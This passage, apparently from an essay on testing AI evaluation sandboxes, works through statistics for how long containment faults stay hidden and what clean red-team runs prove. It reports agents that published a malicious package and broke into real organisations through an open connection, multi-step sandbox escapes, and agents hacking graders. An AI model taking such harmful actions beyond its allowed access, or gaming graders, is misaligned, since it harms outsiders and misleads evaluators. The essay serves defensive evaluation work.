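A new model may also behave better, which can hide a fault in the sandbox. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Five rehearsals with a model that misbehaves 30% of the time have a 17% chance of showing nothing wrong, compared with about 0.03% for a model that misbehaves 80% of the time. An evaluator who wants to test the sandbox should therefore instruct the model to attack it, rather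 than wait to see whether the model misbehaves on its own.

### How long a fault stays hidden

The benefit of frequent testing is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment, and the evaluator tests every *T* days, with probability *d* of finding the fault each time, regardless of earlier results.

The first test comes, on average, half an interval after the fault appears, which is *T*/2 days. The evaluator needs an average of 1/*d* tests to find the fault. One of these is the first test, so the others add (1/*d* − 1) intervals:

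mean hidden time = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

When *d* = 0.8, a fault stays hidden for an average of 5.25 days with weekly tests and 67.5 days with tests every 90 days. The table gives the averages for other cases.

| Interval | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 days | 5.25 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| 90 days | 67.5 | 135 | 405 |

A weekly test that finds only one fault in five can do better than a quarterly test that finds four in five. This is a strong argument for cheap, frequent checks, as long as each check has a fair chance of catching faults that the previous one missed.

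Measuring the time between tests in days can be misleading, however, because agents do their damage during runs. At Irregular's usual pace, a whole evaluation can fit between two weekly tests. A check before every run avoids this problem. Testing immediately after a change is also better than waiting for a fixed date, because it gives the evaluator a chance of *d* of catching a new fault before any agent can use it.

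Irregular's open connection shows how long an easily detectable fault can last. After disclosing three incidents, Anthropic found a fourth from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Irregular had also built that evaluation, which had internet access by mistake too. If one fault caused all four incidents, it lasted about six months. A connection check before each run would probably have found it in January.

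### Estimating the detection rate

An evaluator can estimate *d* by planting harmless defects, called seeded faults, and seeing whether testing finds them. Examples include a route to a server the evaluator owns, a decoy password in shared storage, and a grader that accepts an altered report. The testers should not know what has been planted or where.

If the testers find 16 of 20 seeded faults, the estimate of *d* is 0.8. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.56 to 0.94. With weekly tests, a *d* of 0.8 gives a mean hidden time of 5.25 days, and the interval gives a range of about four to nine days. The estimate is precise enough to show that weekly testing is better than quarterly testing, but not to promise a customer a mean of 5.25 days.

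Real faults cause a bigger problem because repeated tests for them are not independent. A test that misses a fault once tends to miss it again, since neither the method nor the fault has changed. Anthropic first used AI agents to search its transcripts for the relevant runs. It says this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while putting together transcripts for METR. Running the same search every week might never have found it.

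Suppose a weekly test always finds 80% of faults and never finds the other 20%. Seeded faults drawn from the same mixture would give *d* = 0.8, and the formula would predict that faults stay hidden for 5.25 days on average. The faults the test can find would actually stay hidden for 3.5 days on average, and the rest would stay hidden until somebody used another method. If a quarterly expert attack had an independent 50% chance of finding each remaining fault, those faults would stay hidden for 135 days on average. The average for all faults would then be about 30 days, nearly six times the prediction.

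The real mixture may be worse, because people plant the faults they can imagine. Evaluators can compensate by changing the method between tests, for example by using a different team or a model from another developer. They should also list faults discovered through incidents, outsiders or chance, and check whether the regular tests had missed them. Many misses would show that the estimate of *d* is too high.

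### What no failures in *n* runs shows

If an evaluator watches 1,000 ordinary runs and no agent attacks an outsider, the true rate of attacks could still be above zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent runs with no failures, or 0.3% after 1,000 runs. The rule works because, if each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p* and falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

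In Anthropic's first review, agents broke into real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the break-in rate would be about 70 times that. An evaluator would have to watch about 70,400 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in.

One connection check in the misconfigured environment could have revealed the fault behind all six runs. The check takes minutes, while each run with an incident involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The check is so much faster because it needs only an open connection to reveal the fault. An attack on an outsider also requires an agent that finds the connection, a target and a series of harmful decisions.

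The figure of 70,400 is a rough guide. The count was incomplete, since the fourth incident brought the number of runs to seven and the original total left out the transcripts that the search missed. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but Anthropic reports that four of the original six runs affected the same organisation. Those four used the same model and the same scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. An evaluator who never used that scenario could watch a million runs without seeing that attack, while one who used it often might see it within days.

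*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction for trials that come in groups. The correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in a group and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. If an evaluator runs each scenario 100 times and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 70,400 runs provide about as much information as 6,500 independent ones. The chance of seeing an attack then drops from 95% to about 24%. Kaur cautions that this use of the correction is only an approximation, but grouping certainly makes a clean record weaker evidence.

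If 10,000 runs share one configuration, the network connection is open in all of them or in none, so the evaluator has tested only one configuration.

### Kaur's argument

In a preprint, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, uses the rule of three to work out how much a red-team result should change anyone's belief about a model. Kaur rejects both the habit of treating a clean result as proof of safety and the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

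The argument compares two hypotheses: that a model gives harmful output at an elevated rate *p*, and that it does so at an acceptable rate, usually set at *p*/2. A result is evidence for a hypothesis if that hypothesis makes it more likely. For *n* prompts without a harmful answer, the ratio of the two probabilities is

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is uninformative. AdvBench, a common safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and *p* = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the acceptable rate. With *p* = 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the acceptable rate by almost 14.

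Kaur derives from this that if an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can at least halve the odds of elevated risk only when *p* is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no benchmark the evaluator can run is large enough. A clean result can also be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, it is stronger when *p* is above about 0.13%. At *p* = 1%, for example, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers, so finding none is more surprising than finding one.

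The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers, except that an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the last response, has completed only one trial. Such a trial can still be very informative. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at *p* = 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns shift the odds less than ninefold. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

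To measure the first rate, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. Faults planted deliberately in a setup serve the same purpose.

The arithmetic is sound, and Kaur acknowledges that the underlying bound dates from 1983, but the conclusions depend on assumptions that others might reasonably change. If the acceptable rate is close to zero instead of *p*/2, an evaluator needs only about half as many trials. The limit of 100,000 trials is also debatable, since Anthropic reviewed more runs than that in its first search and later scanned 481 million transcripts. However, many of those transcripts must have come from similar tasks, so the number of independent trials was much smaller. Kaur's warning about very rare harms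 therefore seems right, although the exact boundary depends on the budget.

### What carries over to setups

Kaur's most useful point for setup testing is that the rate depends on what the tester counts. A scoring rule that also flags borderline cases raises the rate and can make a rare harm measurable. In Irregular's environments, attacks on outsiders occurred in one run in 23,500. Even 100,000 clean, independent runs would shift the odds only about eightfold toward a rate half that high. By counting open connections instead, a tester could have found one in the first misconfigured sandbox.

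A setup test can also distinguish more clearly between its two hypotheses. For a network, these are that a fault exists and that it doesn't. A connection check very rarely succeeds in a closed network, so it rarely gives a false alarm. Suppose a test finds 80% of faults and gives no false alarms. An evaluator who thought there was a 20% chance of a fault should lower that estimate to about 5% after one clean test. A second clean test with the same method should count for less, because it would probably miss the same faults.

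A single failure matters more when testing containment than when testing a model. One harmful answer in 520 may be consistent with an acceptable rate, but one confirmed way out of a sandbox proves that the sandbox has a fault, however many earlier tests were clean. Graders are more like models here, because a benchmark's users may tolerate a small hack rate.

Kaur also points out that a clean result on one set of prompts does not limit how much harm other prompts could cause, unless the evaluator has a reason to think the two sets are alike. The benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench were quite unlike ordinary users' queries, though Kaur could not compare them with real attacks. An evaluator who tests a copy of the sandbox faces the same problem if its settings differ from the original's. SC Media's *Risk advisory* warns that tests can create confidence in a boundary that nobody has verified.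 For example, a model may decline a forbidden request that the system would have allowed.

### Attempts that build on one another

Counting clean attempts can mislead when agents learn from failure or leave behind work that others can build on. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study evaluations that divide a dangerous task into steps and test an agent several times from the start of each. They find that what a record with no successes implies about a long campaign depends on how much progress a failure erases.

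In their example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails ten tests at each. The evaluator wants to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support that conclusion for a campaign of up to 169 attempts, where each attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same results support it for only 10 attempts.

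Suppose an escape takes four steps, and each try at a step succeeds one time in ten. Over 100 tries, an agent that has to start over from the first step after every failure gets out less than 1% of the time, while an agent that keeps its progress gets out more than 99% of the time.

OpenAI's agents built on one another's notes, so they were closer to the second case. A rehearsal that started every attempt in a clean sandbox would have measured the first case. The evaluator can make the rehearsal match the evaluation either by letting progress build up in the rehearsal or by wiping sandboxes and separating shared services in the evaluation so that progress can't build up there.

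The calculation by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assumes that agents are never more likely to succeed in the real campaign than in the prepared tests, regardless of what has happened earlier. The tests cannot confirm this. The assumption fails if an agent has learned from 50 failures or finds a route around one of the steps.

### What frequent testing costs

The simplest tests mainly use machine time. A one-minute check before each of 100,000 runs takes about 1,700 hours in total, but the checks run in parallel and need no staff unless they find something. Expert attacks need more resources. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that let one operator carry out 674 attacks on a model in roughly three hours. Those attacks covered a narrow selection, and a comprehensive assessment takes closer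 to days. These figures are for red teaming models, and attacks on a setup may take longer because somebody has to build a safe copy of it first.

However, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, researchers at this year's Black Hat security conference reported that red teaming with agents costs a fraction of what it used to. Paying staff to fix the faults may become the larger expense. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic is temporarily assigning 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, though their work covers much more than setup testing.

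Testing also causes delay, but so do incidents. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic's pause in external cyber evaluations had lasted "several weeks". A few days of testing before each major evaluation would be worth the delay if it prevented even one such pause. Such testing is harder to justify for an evaluation without tools or network access, where a failure would at worst produce a wrong score.

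False alarms grow with the number of checks. If a check gives a false alarm 1% of the time, an evaluator who starts 60 sandboxes a night will see at least one on about 45% of nights. Large searches produce far more false alarms. When Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, a first filter flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 77 working years at one minute each. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A broad filter suits an investigation after an incident, but a daily alarm has to be much more selective, or staff will start to ignore it.

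It makes sense to fix containment faults immediately. Grader repairs make new scores harder to compare with old ones, so most should be saved for a new numbered version, with a few older models run on that version to link the scores. A serious grader fault can't wait, because it makes the scores wrong even if they remain comparable.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that conclusions drawn from comparing attack success rates often rest on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. If escapes fall from 50% to 10% of attempts after a repair, the evaluator needs to know whether both tests used the same attacker, budget and definition of an escape.

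But an evaluator who uses the same attacker every time gradually adapts the setup to that attacker. As with BenchJack's patches, a clean result may then show only that one model can't find any more exploits. The evaluator can use the regular attacker to measure progress and bring in a second one less often, without sharing the second attacker's methods with the people who make the repairs.

### Continuous testing in ordinary software

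The case for testing an evaluation setup after every change draws on software teams' practice of running automated tests whenever they change their code. This case rests mostly on reasoning. Nancy Wang describes an engineering routine, and Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, bases his argument for constant red teaming on a mathematical proof. Neither measures how many breaches such testing prevents. According to Help Net Security, Vassilev's proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails on a model, some prompt will make the model disregard them. The proof doesn't apply to a cut network connection.

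Repeated testing has limits in ordinary software too. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that to show with 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in a billion runs, sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. Sampling only from a region with a thousandth of the total probability would reduce this to about three million, but something else would have to rule out failures in the rest. Evaluators can rule those out by removing most of the routes out of a sandbox when they design it.

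BenchJack provides the closest measured results for evaluation setups. After three rounds of attack and repair, the hack rate was below 10% on four benchmarks, but the first repairs had worked best on those four. A single round of repairs worked much less well on benchmarks where the agent still controlled what the grader read. More frequent testing would find those faults sooner but would not make them easier to repair.

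Vassilev aims to make new exploits cost more than attackers are willing to spend. In an evaluation, however, the attacker is an agent whose computing time the evaluator pays for, and it will usually keep going until the budget runs out. Raising the cost of an escape therefore helps only if the evaluator also limits the budget, which may lower the model's measured capability. But evaluators can know when a stronger attacker will arrive, unlike a company that runs a public website, because they choose the date on which a new model enters the sandbox. They can finish the expert attack before then.
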